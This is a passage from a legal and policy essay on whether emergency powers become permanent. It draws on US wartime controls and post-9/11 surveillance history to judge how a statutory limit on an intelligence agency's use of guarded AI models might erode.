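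Posner and Vermeule also argue that the ratchet theory makes implausible assumptions about how rational people are when they consent to such changes. If emergency powers always became permanent, legislators should have learned this by now and should refuse the powers or attach conditions. Sometimes they do. House Republicans insisted on expiry dates for many of the more controversial provisions of the PATRIOT Act, despite vehement objections from President Bush's negotiators. When those dates arrived, Congress extended the provisions several times, then modified them slightly and made most of them permanent. This may have been a ratchet, or Congress may have decided after four years' experience that it wanted the powers.

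An emergency could plausibly weaken a statutory use limit for good, because loosening the limit can take far fewer people than restoring it. Suppose Congress bars the NSA from running a model it guards except to protect that model. During a wave of cyberattacks, the agency's lawyers write an opinion that searching foreign networks for the next attacker counts as protecting the model. The opinion changes what the agency does as soon as its director accepts it, but Congress has to pass a clearer law to reverse it. If the president vetoes that law, an override takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes.

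Unlike the ratchet, this mechanism does not require an emergency, though one would make the lawyers' opinion easier to defend if Congress found out. The mechanism is weaker if someone can sue the agency, because a judge might read the statute as narrowly as the justices did in Endo's case.

### Getting used to lost liberties

The third objection is to the psychological argument, made by some ratchet theorists, that people who live with searches and detentions for long enough no longer mind them. This argument relies on adaptive preferences, the tendency to stop wanting what one cannot have. Posner and Vermeule think it is weak, and *Korematsu* supports them, since Americans came to regret the camps instead of accepting them. In a later exchange, *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule 2004) suggests that emergencies can free people from adaptive preferences. During the Second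 World War, for example, the government encouraged women to work in industry, which had a lasting effect on relations between the sexes.

*Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (Tushnet, 2004) better explains what an emergency changes. An emergency can provide new information about a policy's costs and benefits. The September 11 attacks, for example, showed that airport security had wrongly assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the plane. An emergency can also relax the political constraints on officials without changing what they want. Before 2001, some officials may have valued civil liberties less than most Americans did, but they could not act on that view until the attacks made voters more willing to go along. Tushnet adds that politicians can exploit mental shortcuts such as anchoring, in which the first proposal people hear shapes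 their judgement of later ones, so that a request for unlimited detention makes a week's detention seem modest.

Posner and Vermeule reply that politicians use such tricks in normal times too, for good ends and bad, and that tricks should work less well when people are paying more attention. That may be true of public debate, but a use limit depends on whether an agency's own lawyers, inspectors and overseers are willing to say no, which their reply does not address.

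David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer and another critic of Posner and Vermeule, stresses that emergency measures tend to fall on foreigners and unpopular minorities. Most voters therefore lose little and have no strong reason to demand the old rules back, whether or not anyone's preferences have adapted. Cole's point applies closely to a firewall. If an agency used a model to sift foreigners' messages, those foreigners could not vote in American elections. A developer has lawyers and lobbyists, so it could complain more effectively, but it might also depend on the agency for protection.

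The adaptation that threatens a firewall would happen inside the government. If the NSA ran a guarded model for its own purposes, only the analysts who used it would have anything to get used to, because most people would notice no change in their daily lives.

### Whether lasting change is bad

Posner and Vermeule's fourth objection is that ratchets, if they exist, may not be bad. Their later article lists good changes that came out of American emergencies. The Civil War brought emancipation and the constitutional amendments that followed it, and the Depression brought Social Security and labour regulation. Countries have often extended the vote during or after wars because they could hardly refuse it to soldiers. They say emergencies can unsettle an unjust status quo and make people pay more attention to the common good, and they suggest that judges defer in a crisis partly for this reason.

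The objection is partly right. An agency that used a guarded model under an emergency exception might find that the model detected attacks on hospitals that nothing else caught. Congress would then be right to keep the exception, and someone who looked only at whether exceptions were kept would wrongly count this as a failure. But Posner and Vermeule's list is selective, since the same emergencies also produced the internment camps. Their reason for expecting good results also depends on people arguing openly about what the country needs. Americans fought openly over emancipation and Social Security, but they could not debate a secret interpretation of a use limit.

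### Protections that accumulate

Posner and Vermeule also describe a "libertarian ratchet", an optimistic reversal of the usual theory, in which crises strengthen legal protections over time. The government overreacts in a crisis, the country regrets it, and judges and legislators add safeguards that apply in the next one. Posner and Vermeule criticize this version too. They accept that individual rights may have grown over the long run, but they think that if so, something other than emergencies explains it.

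One case fits the optimistic pattern for a while. In 1950 Congress authorized the detention of suspected spies and saboteurs during an "Internal Security Emergency". No president used the power, even though the Soviet Union had links to Communist groups inside the United States. In 1971 Congress repealed the law and barred the government from detaining citizens except under an act of Congress.

After September 11, President Bush nevertheless held Jose Padilla, an American citizen suspected of plotting a radioactive "dirty bomb" attack, in a navy brig without charge. A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the president could not do this without authority from Congress, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2004 because Padilla's lawyers had filed in the wrong court. The 1971 rule gave his lawyers an argument, but he remained in military custody until 2006.

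Cole has argued that rulings made after an emergency can constrain the government in the next one, and the 1971 rule partly supports him. Congress could strengthen a firewall in the same way by closing the loophole that allowed a known abuse, but it would not respond to an abuse that stayed secret.

### How much power a rational legislature would grant

Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, disputes the common criticism that frightened legislators hand over too much power. The executive usually gains power in an emergency, and most people think it should gain some, so he proposes comparing what it gets with what a rational legislature would grant. Such a legislature would update its estimate of the danger as the evidence warrants and delegate power accordingly. He argues that fear, urgency and the wish for national unity do not systematically push the result above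 that level, because opponents of the executive can exploit them too.

His evidence comes from three laws. One is the authorization for military force that Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks. The White House had asked for power to pre-empt any future "terrorism or aggression" and to spend whatever the president thought necessary. Congress limited the authorization to those responsible for the attacks and those who harboured them. Minutes before the vote, Senate leaders refused to add the words "in the United States", which would have expressly covered the use of force at home.

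The administration wanted the PATRIOT Act to let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds, without review by a judge. Congress limited this detention to seven days and added a right of judicial review. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked Parliament to extend the detention of terrorism suspects from 14 days to 90. Members of Parliament rejected the proposal and settled on 28 days.

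These cases show that legislators can bargain hard even when they are frightened, but they are weaker evidence about whether the final laws granted too much power. Ministers asked for 90 days and got 28, which was too much if a well-informed Parliament would have allowed 20 and too little if it would have allowed 40. The size of the request doesn't show which is true, and Vermeule concedes that the requests were partly opening bids. His article also leaves aside whether the final laws gave the right amount of power.

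He also does not examine how officials later read the laws. The Bush administration argued that the force authorization permitted the NSA to wiretap Americans' international calls without warrants, a program it had kept secret. Tom Daschle, who had led the Senate when it refused to add "in the United States" to the authorization, protested in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that Congress had not granted that power. A firewall faces the same risk. Even if legislators draft it well and refuse a broad exception, the executive could later obtain that exception by interpretation.

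### Ackerman's growing majorities

Ackerman accepts that governments must act after a major terrorist attack, and he doubts that judges can limit the damage on their own. He argues that judges' cycle of deference and regret worked tolerably well when serious emergencies came once or twice in a lifetime. If attacks come every few years, the next crisis begins before judges have finished repairing the legal damage from the last one.

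Tushnet and another law professor, Oren Gross, have suggested instead that officials admit they are breaking the law, so that no court has to stretch it, and then ask the public to approve or punish them. Ackerman fears that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue will not know when to stop. He wants the law to grant emergency powers but require a larger majority for each renewal. The table gives the number of votes this would take in Congress if every member voted.

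| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 |

At the last stage, 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman thinks this would protect legislators who fear seeming weak. They could vote for the powers just after an attack, when a majority would pass them anyway, and then vote against renewal a few months later, having already shown that they take terrorism seriously. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes would also have reason to use the powers more carefully.

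An ordinary sunset clause also requires legislators to vote to extend emergency powers, but a simple majority can keep extending them. Israel has been under a state of emergency since its founding, and its parliament can renew it every year by a simple majority. Poland's constitution is stricter and allows only one 60-day extension, whatever the circumstances. Ackerman thinks this invites officials to break the law if the danger continues.

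Tribe and Gudridge reject Ackerman's plan, partly because it leaves unclear which powers the government would gain in an emergency. They also object to setting aside ordinary constitutional law for a time and then treating what happened as irrelevant. They think the memory of how the country once justified a wrong, as in *Korematsu*, helps restrain it later. Their objections have less force against an exception to a firewall, because Congress could list exactly what an agency may do with a model during an emergency, and the rest of the law would continue to apply.

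A more serious problem is that the US Constitution would be too hard to amend, as Ackerman acknowledges, so he proposes an ordinary statute instead. A later Congress could repeal the escalating majorities in a single bill without an 80% vote, though it would have to do so openly.

The escalator also gives officials a reason to hide what they do, because an executive that needs opposition votes every two months will be tempted to classify anything embarrassing. Ackerman recognizes this, so he wants opposition parties to hold most seats on the oversight committees, with complete and immediate access to documents, and to lead a public inquiry after the emergency ends. For a use limit on AI models, these rules about information matter more than the voting thresholds, because eighty senators cannot judge whether an agency still needs an exception if they do not know how often it has run the model,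 or for what purpose.

### When the use is secret

Korematsu could appeal because the government had prosecuted him, and Rostow could attack the ruling because the Court had published it. When the government uses an AI model in secret, there may be no prosecution to appeal and no published ruling to criticize. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allows warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad. The lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. A person whose messages an agency searched with a secured model would have the same difficulty proving it. So would the model's developer, if the agency ran a copy of the weights on its own computers.

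Secrecy most weakens the objection that the ratchet has no mechanism. Posner and Vermeule point out that judges can reverse a precedent. But judges need a case to do that, and critics need to be able to read the legal reasoning. A secret internal legal opinion may last until a leak, a change of personnel or an inspector general's report exposes it. Some secret programs get judicial review, but the FISA Court, which reviews foreign intelligence surveillance, usually hears only the government's side.

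Lasting change may still be good, but that claim is much harder to defend when only those who want to keep the power can see its benefits. Vermeule's argument is weaker for a similar reason. It relies on the legislature updating on evidence, and the executive would supply nearly all the evidence about its use of secured AI models.

Critics of the ratchet object that the public does not get used to lost liberties. This still holds when the government's use of a model is secret, since people cannot get used to something they don't know about. But it no longer helps the critics much, because the limit can loosen without the public's acceptance. Critics also object that the concept is unclear. Secrecy makes this a practical problem, because outsiders who cannot see the agency's records cannot measure how far practice has moved from the written rule.

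Posner and Vermeule's point about long-term trends holds up best. An agency that can privately interpret the limit on its own use of the models may loosen it a little every year as they become more useful, with or without an emergency. Safeguards that start only when the president declares an emergency would not address this gradual loosening.

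## Wartime controls in the United States: what ended and what remained

Most US controls from the two world wars and the Korean War have known start and end dates, so they are easier to study than a secret interpretation of a rule. Some ended within weeks after the fighting stopped, and others are still law. Comparing the two groups shows roughly which kinds of emergency power tend to last.

### Production boards, price ceilings and ration books

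In July 1917, three months after the United States entered the First World War, the government set up the War Industries Board to decide which factories got scarce materials first. The board had little authority until March 1918, when President Wilson put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge. It then ranked orders by urgency, negotiated maximum prices for steel and copper, and pressed manufacturers to make fewer styles of their products. *Crisis and Leviathan* (Higgs, 2012) lists it among the agencies that ran what people came to call "war socialism". Wilson closed it on 1 January 1919, seven weeks after the armistice.

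By 1925 almost nothing was left of the War Industries Board. But officials remembered how to use its powers, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration revived the idea of industry-wide codes. Its head, Hugh Johnson, had represented the army on the board. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935. Higgs traces another Depression agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, to a First World War lending body.

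The Office of Price Administration affected far more people. Roosevelt created it in 1941, and the Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 gave it legal force. That spring it ordered most shops to charge no more than their highest price in March. Prices kept rising, and in April 1943 Roosevelt brought virtually all wages and prices under federal control. The office also rationed tires, gasoline, sugar, meat and shoes, so families needed stamps as well as money to buy them. Volunteers did most of the work at more than 5,000 local boards.

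Most rationing ended within months of Japan's surrender in August 1945, though sugar rationing went on until 1947. President Truman wanted to keep price ceilings until supplies recovered, but he vetoed an extension he thought too weak, and the ceilings lapsed on 30 June 1946. Consumer prices rose almost 6% in July. Congress restored a weaker version, and ranchers then held back their cattle until shops had little meat. In November voters gave Republicans control of both houses, and a few days later Truman ended nearly all controls except those on rent, sugar and rice. Federal rent control lasted into the 1950s, and New York began running its own.

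Price controls returned twice. The government froze prices and wages in January 1951, during the Korean War, and lifted the ceilings in early 1953. President Nixon imposed a freeze in August 1971 to fight inflation, and most of his controls ended in 1974. These revivals support Higgs's view that people more readily accept what a government has done before. But the controls ended each time. Price ceilings quickly cause shortages, and almost every shopper and shopkeeper has a reason to complain.

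### Spending fell back, but taxes did not

Federal spending was about 10% of GDP in 1940, about 43% in 1943 and 1944, and about 11.5% in 1948, according to the White House budget office's historical tables. If spending would otherwise have stayed at its 1940 level, the retention formula gives (11.5 − 10) / (43 − 10), or about 0.05, meaning that about 5% of the wartime increase remained three years after the war. But the Korean War and the accompanying rearmament had raised spending to about 20% of GDP by 1953, and it has stayed far above its 1948 share since.

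Tax revenue fell much less. It was under 7% of GDP in 1940 and still about 16% in 1948. Before the war about 4 million Americans paid federal income tax, and they paid it the year after they earned the money. By 1945 more than 40 million paid it. The Treasury could not easily collect from so many people after they had spent their wages, so Congress passed the Current Tax Payment Act, which required employers to deduct the tax from each paycheck starting in July 1943.

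Congress never repealed withholding. Milton Friedman, who worked on it as a Treasury economist, later said he wished there were some way to abolish it. Withholding fits Higgs's argument about hidden costs well, since workers are less likely to miss money they never receive. But the war may only have hastened it. Sweden stayed neutral and still began deducting tax from wages in 1947, while France had no general withholding until 2019.

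### A trade law that closed the banks

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917 to stop commerce with Germany and its allies. Section 5(b) also let the president regulate foreign exchange and movements of gold. Congress left that section in place after the war, when it burdened no one.

In March 1933, with bank runs spreading, Roosevelt relied on that clause to close every bank in the country. His legal case was weak, because the country was at peace and the clause excluded purely domestic credit. Three days later, after about forty minutes of debate in the House, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which approved what he had done and extended the clause to any national emergency that the president declared. The wartime power over foreign trade now covered Americans' own money in peacetime, and in April Roosevelt used it to make people hand in most of their gold.

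Later presidents found other uses for the 1917 act. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson restricted American companies' investment abroad, citing the emergency Truman had declared in 1950 over Korea. In 1977 Congress confined new uses of the act to wartime and gave presidents a separate statute for peacetime, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress let existing programs continue, so the embargo on Cuba still depends partly on the 1917 act. Under the new statute the threat must come largely from abroad, and the president must report to Congress. At first the president could freeze foreign property but not confiscate it. The PATRIOT Act relaxed that limit in 2001 for cases in which foreigners attack the United States.

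This is the wartime case closest to a use limit giving way in a crisis. A president acted on a doubtful reading of the law, Congress ratified his reading within days, and it took 44 years to restore part of the limit. The case also meets one of the stronger tests of the ratchet, because presidents used the resulting freedom for purposes unrelated to the bank runs.

### The Defense Production Act

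Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act originally granted seven sets of powers, and in 1953 Congress let four of them expire. These were the powers to requisition property, to set price and wage ceilings, to settle labour disputes and to control consumer and property loans.

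The other three titles are still in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains them. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Title III lets the government pay for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions and various smaller powers, including the power to make voluntary agreements with private companies.

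Without the requisition power, a president could not use the act to seize a developer's model weights outright. A president might use Title I instead, but lawyers disagree about whether an order under it could force a company to supply a product on terms it refuses. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act requiring AI developers to report on their largest training runs and on how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

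The act has always had a sunset clause. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals and two recent lapses, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in the autumn of 2025. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not sign new contracts with a priority rating, but they could arguably keep placing orders under some contracts that already had one, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress has since extended the act to January, then September, then 11 December 2026. The latest extension is a single sentence that replaces one date with another, placed between clauses on food aid and chemical fees in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026). On 3 December, the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for stopgap funding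 until 31 March, so the act may well get another short extension the same way.

Congress could have narrowed the act at those renewals but has often widened it instead. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Levin (2025) listed among the changes a broader definition of national defence and the designation of energy as a strategic material. A joint committee of Congress that had overseen the act stopped work in 1977. Presidents have since used the act for vaccines, clean energy and minerals. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump invoked it for munitions (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), and in October he invoked it for oil drilling and refining. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the act a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

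Grabow is right that the act's purposes have spread, but it is less clear that this is a failure. Congress has openly voted at least $13.1 billion for the act's programs since 2020, and many voters would want a president to speed up vaccine contracts in a pandemic. A bill to renew the act for five years would allow Title I orders only during a declared emergency or disaster. But it would loosen other limits, raising the cap on unspent money in the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion and ending the requirement that Congress approve some of the larger projects by law. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by August.

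The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) identifies four sections of the act that the sunset clause does not cover. Under one of them, the act does not authorize wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them. This limit therefore stayed in force when the act's temporary powers lapsed in 2025, which makes it more useful for a firewall than the long list of renewals.

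### Atomic secrecy becomes a monopoly

The Manhattan Project, the army program that built the first atomic bombs, kept its secrets by the usual wartime means: espionage laws, military orders, employment contracts and the voluntary silence of newspapers. The Office of Censorship, which ran the arrangement with the press, closed in 1945, and atomic secrecy might have faded too.

The War Department's first bill for a permanent atomic agency gave military officers a large role. Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission and fairly open research. In February 1946, the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. McMahon's committee then rewrote the section of his bill on the "dissemination" of information as one on its "control". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August.

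The act went further than wartime secrecy had. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all uranium-235 and plutonium and, apart from small research facilities, every plant that could make them. Nobody could patent a nuclear weapon. James Newman, who helped draft the act, later described it as an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy. The act also created a category called restricted data, which covered almost all information about making nuclear weapons, producing nuclear material or using that material for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as somebody writes it down, even somebody who has never worked for the government. Spies could face the death penalty.

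Congress replaced the act in 1954. Equipment makers and electricity companies wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with allies. The new act loosened the monopoly unevenly.

| Subject | 1946 act | 1954 act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | The commission owns nearly all of them | Companies may own them under licence | Licensing continues |
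| Uranium-235 and plutonium | The government owns all of it | The government still owns it, but companies may use it | Private ownership from 1964 |
| Patents | None on weapons or on producing their material | Companies may patent civilian uses | The ban on weapons patents stands |
| Information | Secret from its creation | Companies with clearances may see some of it | The secrecy rule stands |
| Weapons | Government only | No change | No change |

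The government's monopoly over civilian reactors lasted eight years. It ended a year after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, while the danger was still growing, so the end of an emergency cannot explain the change. Companies that expected to profit from reactors pressed for the change, and no comparable lobby wanted to end the monopoly over weapons. The secrecy rule also still applied to private citizens. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had no access to classified papers. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

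The 1946 act also separated custody of nuclear weapons from their use. Civilians at the commission kept the finished bombs, and the armed forces could have them only on the president's order. Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked for military custody during the Berlin blockade of 1948, and Truman refused. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman sent nine bombs to the air force. The military's share then grew, and by the late 1960s it held all the finished weapons. The separation survived the Berlin crisis but broke down during the Korean War and was never restored. The rule that only the president may order nuclear use has lasted.

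### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The US nuclear arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, then shrank to fewer than 4,000 in 2023. Coyne and Hall attribute much of this reduction to ideology, as they do the fact that the weapons have not been used since 1945. Fear of retaliation is an obvious rival explanation for the non-use, but it cannot account for the first four years, when only the United States had the bomb, though its arsenal was then very small.

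AI models resemble the bomb of 1946 in that foreign spies want both, and the news from Canada shows how quickly one espionage case can lead Congress to tighten a bill it is already considering. The guarding arrangement would be worse for AI, because the NSA would help guard a developer's model and also wants to use it, whereas the commission that guarded the bombs would not itself have used them in war.

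The comparison is weaker on ownership. The government paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project and owned nearly everything it produced, so the 1946 act took little from anybody. AI developers built their models with investors' money and sell access to the public. A government monopoly like the one created in 1946 would mean taking over working businesses and probably compensating their owners. The companies would fight it with the kind of commercial lobbying that helped open civilian reactors to private industry in 1954. A narrower loss of control, in which an agency uses a copy of a model while the company keeps selling it, would meet much less resistance.

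Use of a guarded AI model is also far easier to hide than use of an atomic bomb. An agency could run the model in secret, whereas a president who ordered an atomic strike would have to defend it to the world. The beliefs that Coyne and Hall describe may restrain an act that everyone would see and condemn, but nobody has a similar horror of running a computer program. Fear of retaliation would not restrain the agency either, because the target would not know that the model had been used.

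### Which controls lasted

| Control | In force | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | 1917–1919 | Manufacturers and their customers |
| Price ceilings and rationing | 1942–1947 | Every household |
| Korean War price and wage controls | 1951–1953 | Every household |
| Emergency clause of the Trading with the Enemy Act | Since 1917, narrowed in 1977 | Hardly anyone between emergencies |
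| Income tax withholding | Since 1943 | Most workers, but faintly |
| Defense Production Act, remaining titles | Since 1950 | Mainly government suppliers |
| Atomic secrecy | Since 1942, by statute since 1946 | Scientists and nuclear companies |

Controls that visibly burdened ordinary people ended soon after the fighting, while powers that sat unused for years or operated in secret tended to last. The most likely reason is that a price ceiling gains new opponents every day it is in force. Congress has to act to repeal an unused power, and no lobby asks it to because the power isn't creating opponents.

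The Cold War probably also explains part of why the Defense Production Act and atomic secrecy survived, since it kept those powers useful. But continuing danger cannot explain which powers survived, because Congress let price control and requisition lapse in 1953, at the height of the Cold War, and kept the rest. The evidence on secrecy is thinner because it comes from a single program. Officials may have quietly closed other secret wartime programs that historians have never noticed.

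The military draft does not fit the pattern. Few controls burdened ordinary people more, and the burden was visible to everyone. Congress let the draft lapse in March 1947, as the pattern predicts, but brought it back in June 1948 and kept it until 1973. Higgs counts the 1948 law among the war's legacies. The burden fell mostly on young men, and Americans under 21 generally could not vote until 1971. College students and fathers could often avoid service, and call-ups were low for much of the decade before the Vietnam War. The draft also saved taxpayers money. It ended after the Vietnam War made it deadly and turned politically influential families against it. A visible burden can evidently last for decades if the people who bear it have little political power, which fits Cole's point about foreigners and minorities.

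The rest of the draft law fits the pattern. The 1940 wartime version let the president take over a factory that refused a military order, and Congress included a similar clause in the 1948 law. That clause is still in force, although the draft has ended. When the Defense Production Act lapsed before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush issued an order in January 1991 that relied partly on the clause to keep defence orders ahead of civilian ones. The Act's sunset clause had worked as written, but the government still had a similar power under another law.

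## Surveillance after 11 September 2001: a wall removed and a secret program made law

Most wartime controls restricted companies and households, but the American rule that most resembles a firewall restricted how the government used its own surveillance. For about twenty years before the September 11 attacks, courts and the Justice Department kept foreign intelligence surveillance separate from criminal investigation, a division officials came to call "the wall". FBI agents could wiretap a suspected spy to learn what a foreign government was doing, but prosecutors could not use the same wiretap mainly to build a criminal case. Congress weakened this separation 45 days after the attacks and has not restored it.

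### How the wall went up

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after learning that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for their politics. The act created the FISA Court and a special wiretap order, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause of a particular crime, and the government must normally tell the target afterwards. The target of an intelligence order usually never finds out. A prosecutor short of evidence might therefore prefer an intelligence order, so the act required a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence.

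Many investigations seek both intelligence and evidence for prosecution, and judges had to decide which purpose counted. In 1977, before the act existed, the FBI tapped the phone of David Truong without a warrant. Truong was a Vietnamese activist in Washington who had passed American diplomatic cables to Hanoi. In 1980 a federal appeals court accepted the evidence gathered while agents mainly wanted intelligence, and excluded what they gathered after prosecutors took the lead. Other appeals courts later applied a similar "primary purpose" test to orders under the 1978 act.

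The Justice Department then turned the test into internal rules. In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow. Some of the department's lawyers worried that prosecutors had worked so closely with the agents watching him that his defence could challenge the evidence. Ames pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on the question. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures to prevent the problem from recurring. Agents on an intelligence case had to tell the Criminal Division when they found evidence of a serious federal crime. Prosecutors could advise them on how to keep a prosecution possible, but could not direct or control the investigation.

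As written, the procedures allowed a good deal of cooperation, but the national commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that officials misunderstood and misapplied them almost at once. Although the rules covered contacts between agents and prosecutors, the FBI came to apply them between its own intelligence and criminal agents, sometimes on the same squad. The FISA Court added to the pressure to keep the two sides apart. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications, some of which had misstated how separate the two kinds of investigation were, and the court barred one FBI agent from appearing before it.

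For six years, the limit grew tighter in practice while its text stayed the same, probably because agents took no personal risk by refusing to share information but could ruin a case and their careers by sharing it wrongly. A firewall could make an agency's staff similarly cautious if they expected a judge to examine what they had done, but probably not if they expected nobody to look.

### What the wall cost

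Two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, lived openly in San Diego in 2000. The CIA had already linked them to al-Qaeda but did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001, a failure that had little to do with the wall. The wall did affect the FBI's search for Mihdhar. A New York agent on the criminal investigation of the USS *Cole* bombing asked to join the search, but an analyst at headquarters told him he could not because it was an intelligence matter. He wrote back that someday someone would die, and that the public would not understand why the bureau had held back. The FBI assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him thirty days. Less than two weeks later, Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

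The commission concluded that everyone involved had been confused about the rules. The New York agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the NSA had already cleared its information for him to see. The commission thought the FBI might have found the two men if it had used more people and a different approach, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot.

Fear of the wall also affected the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents in Minnesota arrested on an immigration charge on 16 August 2001. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but officials worried that if an ordinary court refused a warrant, the FISA Court would treat a later intelligence application as a pretext. Headquarters then decided that it could not link him to a foreign power, and nobody applied to either court before the attacks.

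Officials therefore had a serious case for removing the wall, and they did not invent it after the fact to gain power. The commission's findings also suggest a less drastic remedy, telling agents what the rules already allowed. Congress's auditors had reported in July 2001 that agents avoided prosecutors for fear of losing FISA orders. On 6 August the deputy attorney general reminded the FBI of its duty to pass on evidence of crimes, but kept the 1995 procedures in force. Attorney General John Ashcroft nevertheless told the commission in 2004 that the wall was the greatest structural cause of the failure, and he blamed the previous administration for the wall.

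A firewall could be removed in the same way. Suppose hackers shut down several hospitals, and it emerges that the NSA was guarding a model that could have spotted them but believed it was not allowed to run the model. Officials would blame the firewall, even if its text included an exception for that case.

### From "the purpose" to "a significant purpose"

The Bush administration's draft of the PATRIOT Act would have let the government use FISA whenever foreign intelligence was "a purpose" of the surveillance. Senators objected, and Congress settled on "a significant purpose". Another section let officials coordinate with law enforcement without putting the certification at risk. Suppose four-fifths of the reason for a wiretap is to convict a man of financing terrorism and one-fifth is to learn who his contacts are. The wiretap would have failed the old test but passes the new one.

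In March 2002 Ashcroft issued procedures that let prosecutors advise on starting, running and expanding intelligence wiretaps. In May the FISA Court's seven judges unanimously rejected part of the procedures. The judges restored the ban on prosecutors directing or controlling an intelligence case, and required the department to invite its intelligence lawyers to meetings between prosecutors and intelligence investigators. They relied on FISA's minimization rules, which limit how the government keeps and shares what it learns about Americans.

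The government appealed to the FISA Court of Review, a panel of three judges that Congress had created in 1978 and that had never met. On 18 November 2002, in *In re Sealed Case*, the panel ruled for the government. Its opinion had three main steps:

1. The 1978 act had never required the wall. It defined foreign intelligence to include information about espionage and terrorism, which are crimes, and arresting a spy is one way to protect the country from him. The earlier courts had therefore drawn a false distinction.
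2. Congress had accepted that distinction in 2001, however, and had lowered the threshold. The government now needed a real intelligence purpose apart from prosecution, and it had one as long as it had a realistic option of dealing with the target in some other way. If its only aim was to prosecute, the court should refuse the order.
3. The arrangement was constitutional because FISA's safeguards, weighed against the threat of terrorism, made the surveillance reasonable. The judges admitted that the constitutional question had no definitive answer.

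The government was the only party to the case, although civil liberties groups and defence lawyers filed briefs. Because the government had won, nobody could appeal, and in 2003 the Supreme Court refused to let the American Civil Liberties Union step in to do so. A judge in Oregon held the new test unconstitutional in 2007, in a suit by Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer whom the FBI had wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An appeals court threw out that decision because such a ruling could not remedy the injury he still claimed. Other appeals courts have upheld the test. The PATRIOT Act had set the change to expire on 31 December 2005, but Congress briefly extended it and then made it permanent in March 2006.

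The history of the wall is strong evidence for the ratchet claim. Congress loosened a use limit in a crisis, the courts approved, and the change outlasted its original expiry date. As with spending, though, it is hard to know what would have happened without the crisis. If the Court of Review was right about the 1978 act, the wall was added later, and removing it restored the original rules. Officials were also trying to loosen it before the attacks. The Justice Department's yearly counts help a little. The FISA Court approved 697 applications in 1995 and 1,012 in 2000, a rise of about 45%. It approved 934 in 2001 and 2,176 in 2006, about 800 more than another 45% rise would have produced. But agents had many more terrorism cases after 2001, and nobody has published how many of the approved applications would have failed the old test.

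### The president's secret program

On 4 October 2001, three weeks before he signed the PATRIOT Act, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some communications without following the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). His officials were asking Congress to loosen FISA at the time. Under what government inspectors later named the President's Surveillance Program, the NSA collected international calls and emails when it suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected records of Americans' calls and internet messages in bulk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the administration considered FISA's procedures too burdensome and claimed authority under other legal theories.

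John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions supporting the program, and for more than a year hardly anyone else in the department could read them. His successors found serious flaws in his reasoning. In March 2004 James Comey, acting attorney general while Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to certify the program as lawful. Bush renewed it without his certification, and changed it only when Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign.

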